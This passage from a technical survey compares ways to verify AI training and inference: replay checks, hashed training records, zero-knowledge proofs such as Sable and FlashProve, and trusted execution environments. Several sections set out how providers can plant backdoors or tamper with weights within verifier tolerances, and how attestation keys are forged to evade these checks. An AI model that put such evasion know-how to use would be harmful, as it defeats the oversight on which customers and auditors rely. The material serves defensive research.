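In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker can do within the tolerance. Their attacker picks examples that the model only just gets right. During training he pushes the weights towards a particular wrong answer for each one, as far as he can without failing the check. The table shows how often he succeeded when the verifier compared weights, as in proof-of-learning.

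| Model | Checkpoint at every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Honest runs drift further apart the longer they go on, so a verifier with fewer checkpoints has to allow larger differences, and an attacker can make larger changes without being caught.

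The attacker never succeeded against Su and colleagues' own check. Their verifiers replay a segment and compare gradients instead of weights, because the small step size makes tampering harder to see in the weights. The verifiers also look at how the differences are distributed across the gradient's entries, since one overall distance can hide a large change in a few entries. Su and colleagues set the limits on these differences by measuring honest runs on ten types of GPU.

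Su and colleagues estimated the computation and storage required when a company fine-tunes one layer of Qwen3-4B for a million steps and saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. If a committee of five replays 5% of the segments, total computation rises by 14.3%. The checkpoints and records take about 46 gigabytes, compared with more than 90 terabytes if the company saved a checkpoint at every step.

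Limits measured in one setting do not always suit another. Su and colleagues wrongly rejected 1.1% of the honest segments when they applied limits from a mathematics dataset to a general one. The committee in their example replays 25 segments, so if the errors are independent, an honest provider would fail the audit about one time in four.

A committee that replays 5% of the segments has only a 5% chance of catching a provider who tampers with one. Su and colleagues therefore require a deposit, which the provider loses if the committee catches him. In their example, $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But the deposit has to grow with the value of cheating. If a successful attack is worth V to the provider, the committee catches it with probability p, and it wrongly rejects honest work with probability η, their formula requires a deposit of roughly

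(1 − p)V / (p − η)

when V is much larger than the payment for the job. For a backdoor worth a million dollars, with p = 5% and η = 0.5%, that is about $21 million. A modest deposit can deter a provider who wants to save computing time, but not a well-funded saboteur.

### A record of every update

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's computer keeps a record of every update. Each entry contains hashes of the data and of the model's state before and after the update. It also contains a hash of the previous entry, so the trainer cannot rewrite the history later. After writing these hashes, the computer derives a random number from them that determines whether it must replay the update, so the trainer cannot know in advance which updates will go unchecked.

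Hashing all the weights after every update would take too long. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash a model with eight billion parameters and its training state. Liu and Sharma instead hash a much smaller *sketch* of the weights, which they compute by multiplying each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q with l columns. A change δ to the weights leaves the sketch the same only if δQ = 0, and they prove that such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it affects. If Q has 100 columns, an attacker can't secretly change one weight without changing at least 100 others in the same row. Each replay also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, so these extra changes make the attacker easier to catch.

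The guarantee for hidden changes is weaker than the simple sampling formula implies. If the computer replays 1% of the updates and the attacker's hidden changes affect a tenth of the weights, the chance of catching each change is only 0.1%. The chance of catching at least one of 300 changes is then about 26%, not the 95% given by the simple formula. In the experiments, however, tampering with the training data was detected at almost exactly the rate the simple formula predicts. Liu and Sharma also trained a model to evade the sketch, but the sketch still detected every altered version they report.

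They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, with 1% of the updates replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This was a favourable case because the model was split between two GPUs, which spend part of their time exchanging data, and much of the extra work fitted into those pauses.

The main weakness is that the replays happen on the trainer's own computer. The verifier reads the record but doesn't repeat any training, so it has to trust the program that writes the record, called the attestor. Liu and Sharma obfuscate, or scramble, the attestor's code so that the trainer cannot easily extract its keys or change what it does. They assume that he will not manage to do either. Their proofs allow for a cryptographically secure attestor, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster.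 The attestor also runs in the same Python process as the trainer's code, and they describe their protection there as "best-effort". The trainer can study the attestor for as long as he likes. If he publishes his data and some checkpoints, outsiders can replay updates on their own computers and rely on the attestor less.

Outsiders can check more when the trainer discloses more. The record contains a hash of every short passage in the training data. When the data, training procedure and weights are all open, a verifier can confirm whether a particular text was used in training. When only the weights are open, the verifier can still look up the questions of a public test to see whether the trainer used them, but cannot confirm that the model was trained on the claimed dataset. If customers can only send queries, neither check is possible.

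These checks have gaps even in an open run. A hash matches only exact wording, so it would miss test questions that a trainer had paraphrased. Liu and Sharma make no claims about the starting weights, so the verifier still needs a public seed to rule out a backdoor planted in them.

### Having a chip record the run

Hardware can be used to verify a training run without repeating it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and the company Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers, to record the software that the machine loads. Unlike a TEE, a TPM does not isolate a program from the rest of the machine.

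When the server starts, the TPM records hashes of its basic software and important system files. AICert then adds the training program, the data and the finished weights, and produces a certificate that ties them together. Anyone with a copy of the data can check it against the certificate.

Aguirre and Millet turned to hardware because they considered it generally infeasible to reproduce a model's weights by retraining. Srivastava and colleagues had reproduced the weights of small models a few months earlier, but doing so remains impractical for the largest ones. AICert removes the need to retrain, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and the company that runs it. The demonstration used virtual TPMs, which are software versions of the chip, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the verifier has to trust Microsoft as well.

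The demonstration covered only fine-tuning. When Aguirre and Millet published it, no outside expert had audited the system, nobody had tested how well it withstood attacks, and it could not detect poisoned data. It also worked only with data that anyone could download, which rules out hospital records but suits a transparent pipeline, where the inputs are already public.

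## Cryptographic proofs with and without zero knowledge

Checking a model's output by re-execution requires a machine that can run the model. A customer's phone can't run it, and neither can a program on a blockchain, but both can check a succinct proof of the output with little computation. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the model secret, which is unnecessary when the weights and inputs are open.

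### What the proof shows

The prover and the verifier both know the public values x. For one answer from a language model, x = (c, q, y), where c is a commitment to the weights, q is the prompt and y is the answer. The proof shows that the prover knows values w such that a relation R(x, w) holds. In this example, w contains the weights and every number the model computed between the prompt and the answer. The relation holds if the weights match c, each number follows correctly from the earlier ones, and the computation ends in y.

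Practical proof systems aim to show that the prover actually has a suitable w, whereas textbooks often say only that one "exists". Proving existence would be too weak with a hash-based commitment, because some other file with the same digest might produce whatever answer the provider likes. Requiring the prover to have w avoids this problem because nobody can find such a file.

If the weights are secret, the customer has to get c from someone else. The proofs then show that every answer came from the same weights, a guarantee that Juels and Koushanfar call model consistency. If the weights are open, the customer can download them, compute c and know which model it represents. Anyone with a large enough machine could also compute the rest of w from the weights and the prompt, so nothing in w needs to be hidden. But the prover still has to account for all of w, which is as long as before.

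Zk-rollups are the best-known use of succinct proofs without secrecy. An operator processes a large batch of transactions on its own machine, then publishes the data needed to reconstruct the new balances and a proof that it followed the rules. The blockchain's other computers check the proof instead of repeating the transactions. Users need the published data to show what they own if the operator disappears. "Zk" stands for zero knowledge, but anyone can look up the balances in a typical rollup, which uses the proof only because it is quick to check.

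### Where the work goes

A proof system first expresses the model as arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime p, so values wrap around to 0 at p. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that recur in proofs of neural networks: sumcheck, lookups and commitments.

*Sumcheck* handles matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum. It convinces the verifier that the total is correct without requiring him to add up the terms. For example, the terms of a four-term sum can be numbered with two binary digits, as g(0,0) = 1, g(0,1) = 2, g(1,0) = 3 and g(1,1) = 4. The formula g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b gives these four values and is also defined for any other a and b. The prover claims the total is 10.

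1. The prover sends the line s(a) = g(a,0) + g(a,1) = 3 + 4a. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random a, say 5, and computes s(5) = 23.
3. The prover sends the line t(b) = g(5, b) = 11 + b. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 12 = 23.
4. The verifier picks a random b, say 7, and computes t(7) = 18. He now needs only one value of g, and g(5,7) is indeed 18.

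If the prover had claimed a total of 11, she would have had to send a false line in step 1, such as 3 + 5a. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and real systems draw a and b from a huge range, so the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random a. She then has to send another false line in the next round to defend that value, and so on until the verifier computes g itself and finds the mismatch. The verifier needs only one round for each binary digit, or 15 rounds for 32,768 terms, but the prover has to go through all the terms.

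In practice, the prover sends the whole record at once instead of exchanging messages with the verifier. She gets each "random" number by hashing everything in the record so far, and she cannot control the result.

*Lookups* handle steps that are awkward to write as sums and products, such as the exponentials that turn a model's scores into probabilities. Both sides agree on a table of correct input and output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair she used is in it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, turns each pair into a single number and compares two sums of fractions. If the prover used 2, 2 and 5, and the table contains 2, 5 and 7, then for every Z

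1/(Z−2) + 1/(Z−2) + 1/(Z−5) = 2/(Z−2) + 1/(Z−5) + 0/(Z−7)

If the prover had used a 3, the left side would contain 1/(Z−3), and no term on the right side could match it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z.

Because the sum is computed modulo p, a prover could cheat by using the false value 3 exactly p times. The fractions would then add up to p/(Z−3), which is zero modulo p, and the test would miss the false value. Solberg's p is about 2.1 billion, and running 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion lookups, more than enough to repeat a false value p times. He therefore tests the lookups in groups of at most 1.07 billion.

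*Commitments* let the verifier obtain the last value that sumcheck needs without reading the huge number of entries in w that it depends on. The prover commits to these entries beforehand and later proves the value against the commitment. In Sable, the prover first uses an error-correcting code to stretch each column of numbers to twice its length, then builds a Merkle tree over the result. After encoding, any two different columns differ in more than half of their positions, so checking a limited number of random positions is enough to catch a false one.

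Xia and colleagues give four reasons why all this takes so much longer than running the model:

- AI chips are built for short, imprecise numbers, and proofs need exact arithmetic modulo p.
- The prover has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it processed one layer at a time.
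- The prover has to encode and hash all this data, or do even heavier arithmetic on it.
- Data that do not fit in the GPU's memory have to move in and out.

None of the four has anything to do with secrecy. A prover who hides nothing still has to do this work.

### Sable, a proof system for open weights

Solberg, at MoonMath.ai, built Sable without zero knowledge. Its main test model is Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights anyone can download. On one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Sable proves a run of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, which costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster, though it ran on newer hardware.

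The proof covers the entire answer. When the model chooses tokens at random, the seed depends on a number the customer supplies, so the provider cannot choose a seed for its own benefit. The relation also specifies when the model must stop. Otherwise, a provider could cut "Yes, unless you have kidney disease" after the first word and still have a valid proof.

Solberg avoids the rounding differences between honest machines by replacing the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. The provider has to serve this whole-number version because the proof does not cover the original. The whole-number version is slightly worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher, and its top choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. Converting two newer Qwen models lowered their scores by at most 1.6 points on a test of general knowledge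 and 1.7 on school mathematics. The whole-number version handles a single request about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version, but runs at 79% of that version's speed when the server writes 32 answers at once.

Running the whole-number model takes about two seconds, and producing a Sable proof of the run takes 41 to 50 times as long. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. A customer who has the weights and a suitable GPU can therefore repeat the run and get exactly the same numbers much faster than they could check the proof. In a transparent pipeline, Sable is useful mainly to people who lack the GPU or don't want to download about 32 gigabytes of weights to check one answer.

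Sable doesn't yet serve the people who need it most, because its proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, which is far too big for a blockchain and inconvenient on a phone. The usual remedy is *recursion*, in which the prover makes a second, smaller proof that a verifier would have accepted the first. Solberg has built only the part that proves the hashing, and he describes Sable as a tool for auditors until the rest exists.

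Open weights also help when a provider refuses to answer. On some inputs, an intermediate value could leave its permitted range, and an honest prover would then be unable to produce a proof. A dishonest provider could falsely claim that this had happened to avoid answering a question. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, but someone who knows the weights might find one by searching. If the weights are open, the customer can run the input and check whether a value leaves its range.

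### How proofs can leak a model

Sable would be a bad choice for a secret model. Every proof reveals the stretched columns of weights at a few random positions, so more information about the weights leaks as proofs accumulate.

The error-correcting code treats a column of 2²³ weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores 2²⁴ of the polynomial's values. Any 2²³ of these values determine the polynomial, just as two points determine a line. Sable stores the values in groups of four, which makes 2²² groups, and each proof opens 153 of them at random. Someone who has collected T proofs has seen, on average, this share of the groups:

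1 − e^(−153T / 2²²)

He needs half of them, which takes T = 2²² × ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000 proofs. He can then recover the weights with linear algebra. One GPU would need about 20 days to make that many proofs, so a provider with 500 GPUs would reveal enough to recover its model in about an hour. Several customers could pool their proofs.

This is harmless for Qwen2.5-32B because its weights are already public, but the prompts may not be. A Sable proof also reveals some of the numbers the model computed from the prompt. If a provider proved several customers' requests together, each customer would learn something about the others' questions. Solberg therefore limits each batch to one customer's requests, unless the proof goes to an auditor who may see them all.

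### FlashProve, a proof system for hidden weights

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic announced FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a customer who cannot tell whether a routing service has secretly swapped in another model or an attacker has tampered with the text in transit. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so a provider can commit to a closed model and prove that its answers came from that model without revealing the weights.

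The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are open. It is a *mixture of experts*, meaning each token passes through only a few of its many parts. Each token uses about 16 or 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| GPU for proving | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Tokens per request | 4,096 | 1,024 |
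| Tokens proved per second | 44 | about 110 |
| Proof size | 141 MB (134.8 MiB) | 18.8 MB |
| Checking time, one CPU core or thread | 19 seconds | about 21 seconds |
| Proving time relative to inference | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |

In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead averaged about 72 and was 94 under the heaviest load. She and Solberg give nearly the same proof size and speed, but she puts the memory needed outside the GPU at about 290 gigabytes and he at 260.

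FlashProve's commitment hides the weights but must eventually be replaced. Each proof reveals a little information, as with Sable's commitment, and the random values that protect FlashProve's can presumably cover only a limited number of openings. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, close to Pogorelec's figure of roughly 16 million. The provider then has to commit again, which takes about 39 minutes. Sable's commitment is a plain Merkle root, so it can be used indefinitely if the leak is acceptable.

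Later the same month, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presented a commitment that stays hiding with repeated use. The system also works with the floating-point arithmetic that providers already use instead of requiring whole numbers, and accepts a range of rounding at each operation. It can also keep a provider's instructions and the model's reasoning secret, which Sable cannot do because its customer has to see every token that the model read.

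Secrecy also requires more of the software to be correct. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts only true claims and does not reveal secret data. They released two verifiers, a fast one and a slow reference version written in Lean, which gave the same result on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the prover was not formally checked in this way. This hardly matters for a transparent pipeline, where a faulty prover can at worst produce proofs that the verifier rejects. But a zero-knowledge prover with a fault, such as a poor source of random numbers, could produce valid proofs that leak the weights, and the verifier would not detect the leak.

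### How much of the cost is secrecy

Comparing the speeds of Sable and FlashProve is not a reliable way to measure how much time zero knowledge adds. Sable proves 44 tokens a second on a model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters for each token, or about 1.4 trillion parameter-tokens a second. FlashProve proves 111 tokens a second with 16.15 billion parameters in use, or about 1.8 trillion. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that secrecy adds no time or even saves some. Solberg reports that FlashProve takes 6 to 11 times less time per active parameter than Sable does on a mixture of experts, which would imply an even larger saving.

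The comparison doesn't support that, because too much else differs, including the GPUs and the text lengths. The work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length, so Sable's longer texts take more work per token. At 16,384 tokens, relating tokens to each other accounts for about half of Sable's work.

The two proofs also establish different things. By default, a FlashProve proof certifies only one token, the model's top choice after a given text, although the prover has to process the whole text to prove this. An optional mode covers every token in a reply but applies a looser test than requiring each to be the top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as valid. Sable covers every token in a reply, random sampling, and truncation.

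Even the overheads have different baselines. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a standard program for serving models. Solberg compared Sable with his own serving program, which takes 2.7 times as long to read a prompt as a standard 8-bit one. Against a standard program, Sable's overhead for reading prompts would be above 100.

A fair test would run the same prover on the same model with and without zero knowledge. Solberg writes that adding zero knowledge to Sable would require random values in every column, random salt in the Merkle tree, and masks over the prover's sumcheck messages. These techniques are standard, but nobody has yet combined them with a prover that processes a model layer by layer as Sable does. They mostly add random numbers to data that the prover already encodes and hashes, so they are unlikely to increase the prover's work severalfold.

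The larger change is in the overhead of proving itself. In 2025 Arun and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at a factor of 10,000 or more, and a year later both systems had reduced it to around 100 or less. That makes proofs practical for some valuable answers, whether or not the model is secret. An open pipeline still allows a check that takes much less computation than a proof, because one honest rerun takes about as much as the original answer. Giving up secrecy therefore saves a great deal of computation if it allows the verifier to rerun the model, but probably not much if the verifier asks for a proof anyway.

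A proof would still be worth paying for in a headline market. If the proof were small enough, the contract that pays the traders could settle at once, without waiting for challengers. The proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which is trivial for a market worth thousands of dollars, and the only obstacle is its size.

### Proving only part of a run

A verifier who accepts some risk doesn't need a proof of every operation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace the full proof with random samples. The provider commits to the weights and all the intermediate values of a run. The verifier then follows random paths through the network, and at each step the provider opens the values and weights involved so the verifier can repeat the arithmetic. This takes milliseconds, whereas the full proofs they compare it with take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

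The guarantee is weaker because a path touches only a tiny part of the network. Any path through a layer will reveal an error if every value in that layer is wrong, but most paths will miss a few wrong values among thousands. The method is therefore safest when a provider cannot get the answer it wants by changing a few values, which depends on the neural network and cannot be guaranteed by cryptography. Customers who send many queries get many chances to catch a provider who cheats regularly.

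Opening weights also gradually reveals them, as Sable does. An open model's weights are already public, so this kind of spot check suits a transparent pipeline particularly well.

A provider can instead commit to the values that pass from each layer to the next, and then prove a few whole layers chosen at random. Suppose the model has 64 layers and the provider proves eight. If it skipped the work in half of the layers to save money, the chance of catching it is about 99.8%. If it falsified a single layer to change one answer, the chance is only one in eight. After 20 answers falsified this way, the chance of having caught it at least once rises to 93%, but in a market that settles once, it stays at one in eight. Unlike opened paths, proofs of single layers can be zero-knowledge, so this compromise also works for a closed model.

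### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover every update, and each update depends on the one before. In 2023, Garg and colleagues gave the first formal definition of a zero-knowledge proof of training and built one for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in machine learning. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues extended these proofs to deep networks with a system called Kaizen. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each update.

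Later systems handle much larger models, mostly by proving less. *Low-rank fine-tuning* keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, so the prover can commit to the original weights once. Xia and colleagues found that the work of opening that commitment stays nearly constant as the training texts grow from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values increases. The low-rank system VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the update itself. At that rate, a short job of 1,000 updates would take between 34 and 69 hours to prove. Another system, VFT, can combine the proofs of all updates into one certificate for the whole run.

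When data and weights are open, replaying a random sample takes far less computation than a full proof. It added 14.3% to the computation in Su and colleagues' fine-tuning example, against roughly 100,000% for a full proof. The proof's clear advantage is that it catches a single false update as reliably as a thousand, which could justify the extra computation for a short, sensitive fine-tuning job. A thousandfold overhead is infeasible for pretraining a large model, which already occupies a data centre for weeks or months.

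zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, avoids the training run altogether. Its name suggests a proof of training, but it shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The cost therefore doesn't depend on how many updates the trainer made. For one text of 512 tokens, Xia and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and these times include only the operations that the proof covers. The auditor can check the result in under half a second.

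From this, the auditor learns how well the model performs, but not what data it was trained on. A trainer could use stolen medical records or leave out a dataset he had promised to include, and the model might still reach the claimed score. A backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents would also go unnoticed unless the auditor's inputs contained the trigger. If the trainer publishes the weights, the auditor can run the model on his own inputs and compute the score without any proof.

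## What it costs to compute on hidden data

The case for transparent pipelines assumes that secrecy takes extra resources. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) measured the difference in a single system that can run a neural network with integrity alone or with both integrity and secrecy.

In 2018 only CPUs had TEEs. A GPU in the same machine could run a neural network at least 50 times faster than the TEE, but the machine's operator could tamper with the GPU's computation. Slalom therefore sends only the matrix multiplications to the GPU, and the TEE checks the results and does the rest of the computation. Matrix multiplications make up almost all the work, about 98.5% of the computation in the image classifier VGG16.

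### Freivalds' check

Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a much faster way to check a claimed product C. The verifier picks a list s of n random numbers and tests whether

Cs = A(Bs)

The verifier computes Bs, multiplies the result by A, and computes Cs. Each step takes n² multiplications, so the check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, about 1,365 times fewer.

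Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With s = (1, 2), the verifier computes Bs = (17, 23), then A(Bs) = (63, 143). It also computes Cs = (63, 145) and rejects C because the two results differ.

A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes only if the random numbers cancel the error. The chance of that is at most one divided by the number of values each entry of s can take. Tramèr and Boneh used about a million possible values and ran the check twice per layer, so a cheating host would fool the TEE on a 50-layer network less than once in 22 billion attempts. The check needs exact arithmetic, so they converted the models to use whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

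A model's weights stay the same between queries, so the TEE can do part of the check once and reuse s. It then has to keep s as a small secret, even when the data and the model are public. A host who knew that s was (1, 2) could add 2 to one entry of a row and subtract 1 from the next, and the two errors would cancel.

### Adding random masks

With the check alone, the GPU's operator can read every input. To prevent this, the TEE adds a list of random numbers r to a layer's input x and sends only the sum. Matrix multiplication is linear, which means that

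f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

The TEE has computed f(r) in advance and subtracts it to get f(x). To the operator, x + r looks like random noise. The TEE must use each r only once, because the operator could subtract two inputs masked with the same r and learn the difference between the original inputs.

Slalom was 6 to 20 times faster than running the whole network inside the TEE when it provided only integrity, and 4 to 11 times faster when it also provided secrecy. Adding secrecy reduced the speedup for VGG16 from 20.3 to 10.7 times, nearly halving it, and from 6.4 to 4.1 times for a variant of MobileNet, a network designed for phones.

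These figures leave out the work done in advance, so they understate the computation that secrecy requires. The TEE needs a fresh f(r) for every layer of every query, and computing it takes the same slow multiplications that Slalom was meant to avoid. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile only if the machine has idle time between bursts of queries. The preparation for the integrity check, by contrast, happens once per model. Tramèr and Boneh also could not extend the masks to training, where the weights change after every batch, making the prepared values useless.

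### Confidential GPUs

Slalom's speeds are now outdated because NVIDIA extended TEEs to GPUs in 2023. A GPU in confidential mode computes about as fast as usual. The delays come from encrypting the data and commands that pass between the GPU and the CPU.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the confidential mode of an H100 slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by just under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the large model wrote only about 2.5 tokens a second, too slowly for a small delay to make a noticeable difference. They had compressed it to four bits per weight to fit it on one GPU. Most of the team worked at Phala Network, which makes software for running programs in TEEs.

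Other measurements on the H100 vary. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) report a loss of 4 to 8% in *Confidential LLM Inference*. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that the unprotected GPU handled 11.5 to 21.1% more work than the protected one. They advise companies to plan for 15 to 25% more capacity.

Software may explain much of this spread. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. The serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling the commands removed most of the delay. Confidential mode reduced speed by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by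 30 to 40% with standard software. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

Training on eight GPUs took about 10 to 13% longer in a TEE, because the GPUs constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it. That is slightly less than the 14.3% that Su and colleagues calculated for replaying one in twenty steps of a fine-tuning job, and the TEE covers every step. For inference, a full rerun doubles the GPU time, while a TEE adds only 1 to 3% with well-configured software. Even a 40% loss of speed adds only about two thirds. A private pipeline can therefore need less computing power than a transparent one.

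A TEE also provides integrity and secrecy together. A company that already uses one to prove which model it ran can keep its inputs secret with almost no extra overhead, so publishing them would save little.

The training figures come from a single machine, though, and developers train large models on thousands. On the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network, so data for other machines must take a slower path through the processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds.

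### Private inference services

Several large companies now offer AI services of this kind. In September 2026, Google's Private AI Compute gained a memory that lasts between sessions (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). Meta promises private conversations with its AI on WhatsApp (TechRepublic, *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, 2026). OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of business customers in November (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026).

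Demand for confidential computing seems strong. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisations already used it in production and another 57% said theirs were testing it.

Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read what customers send to its Model Vault. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the company plans to publish the serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Customers need public code even when their data is hidden, because attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct" (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

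### What a stolen attestation key can do

The main drawback of a TEE is that customers have to trust it, and in 2025 researchers showed how much trust that takes. A server's processor encrypts the data a TEE keeps in the memory chips. To protect far more memory than before, Intel switched to simpler encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. AMD's encryption has the same weakness.

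Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited deterministic memory encryption in *TEE.fail*, using a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had priced such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000. When Intel's attestation software signs a report, it uses a secret number to choose which entries to look up in a small table. The researchers matched each ciphertext to its table entry, then recovered the attestation key by observing a single signature. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces another attack of that year, Battering RAM, to the same kind of encryption.

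An attacker who has the key can sign a report that any program is running in a genuine TEE, even if it is running on an ordinary computer. This breaks secrecy, because a patient who checks the forged report will encrypt her medical question to a key that the attacker holds. It also breaks integrity, because the attacker can run a cheaper model or make up the answer and still present a valid attestation that the agreed model produced it. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU jobs with no protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

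The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks remain outside what its TEEs are meant to resist, and AMD says the same of its own in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, but many blockchain projects let anyone join with their own machine, which gives the people whom users distrust unsupervised access to the hardware.

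*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat, such as a large cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues mention lists of approved processors in secure locations. Both help, but they require some of the trust in the host that TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

A newer device, built from only $159 in parts, makes the memory silently discard new data, so the processor keeps working with old data that the attacker chose (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). On Intel's current TEEs, this lets an attacker forge an attestation. Someone needs physical access to the machine once to install the device, and *DDRop* points out that a technician could do this, or a supplier before delivery.

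Guards and locked doors don't stop attacks that use only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from Milan processors, the first generation with AMD's current TEE. A firmware update normally gives the chip a new attestation key, which locks out anyone who stole the old one. But the chip derives all these keys from the root secret, so an attacker who has it can forge attestation reports for any firmware version. *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on AMD's TEE, which lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge reports.

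A user can also check a legitimate server's genuine attestation and then unknowingly send the data to a compromised server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that found this flaw in connections combining TLS with attestation. It affected the system behind Meta's private AI features on WhatsApp.

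A broken TEE does much less damage in an open pipeline than in a private one. If the operator of a headline market forges an attestation, any trader with a copy of the model can rerun it and show that the answer is wrong. If a private pipeline leaks a patient's question, the leak cannot be undone, and she may never find out about it. An open pipeline, such as an oracle for public pages, can also compare results from several manufacturers' TEEs without creating more places where secrets could leak.

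### Secrecy without trusted hardware

*Secure multi-party computation* splits the data among several computers so that none of them can read it. To share the number 7 between two servers, a user could send 58 to one and 49 to the other. All sums keep only their last two digits, so 58 + 49 = 107 becomes 7. Each share on its own is a random number. Slalom's masks work the same way, with r in the TEE and x + r on the GPU. The servers can add hidden numbers, or multiply them by public weights, without exchanging messages. They do have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or find out which is larger, and a neural network needs such operations in every layer. The method also fails if the servers collude and combine their shares.

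*Homomorphic encryption* needs only one server, which computes on the encrypted data directly. An insecure toy version of the RSA cipher shows how. It encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. If the server multiplies 8 by 31, it gets 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. That is the encryption of 8, so the server has multiplied 2 by 4 without decrypting either number. Modern schemes can add as well as multiply, which is enough to approximate a neural network. For security, they mix a little random noise into each encrypted number. The noise grows with every operation, and the server has to reduce it from time to time with a very slow procedure.

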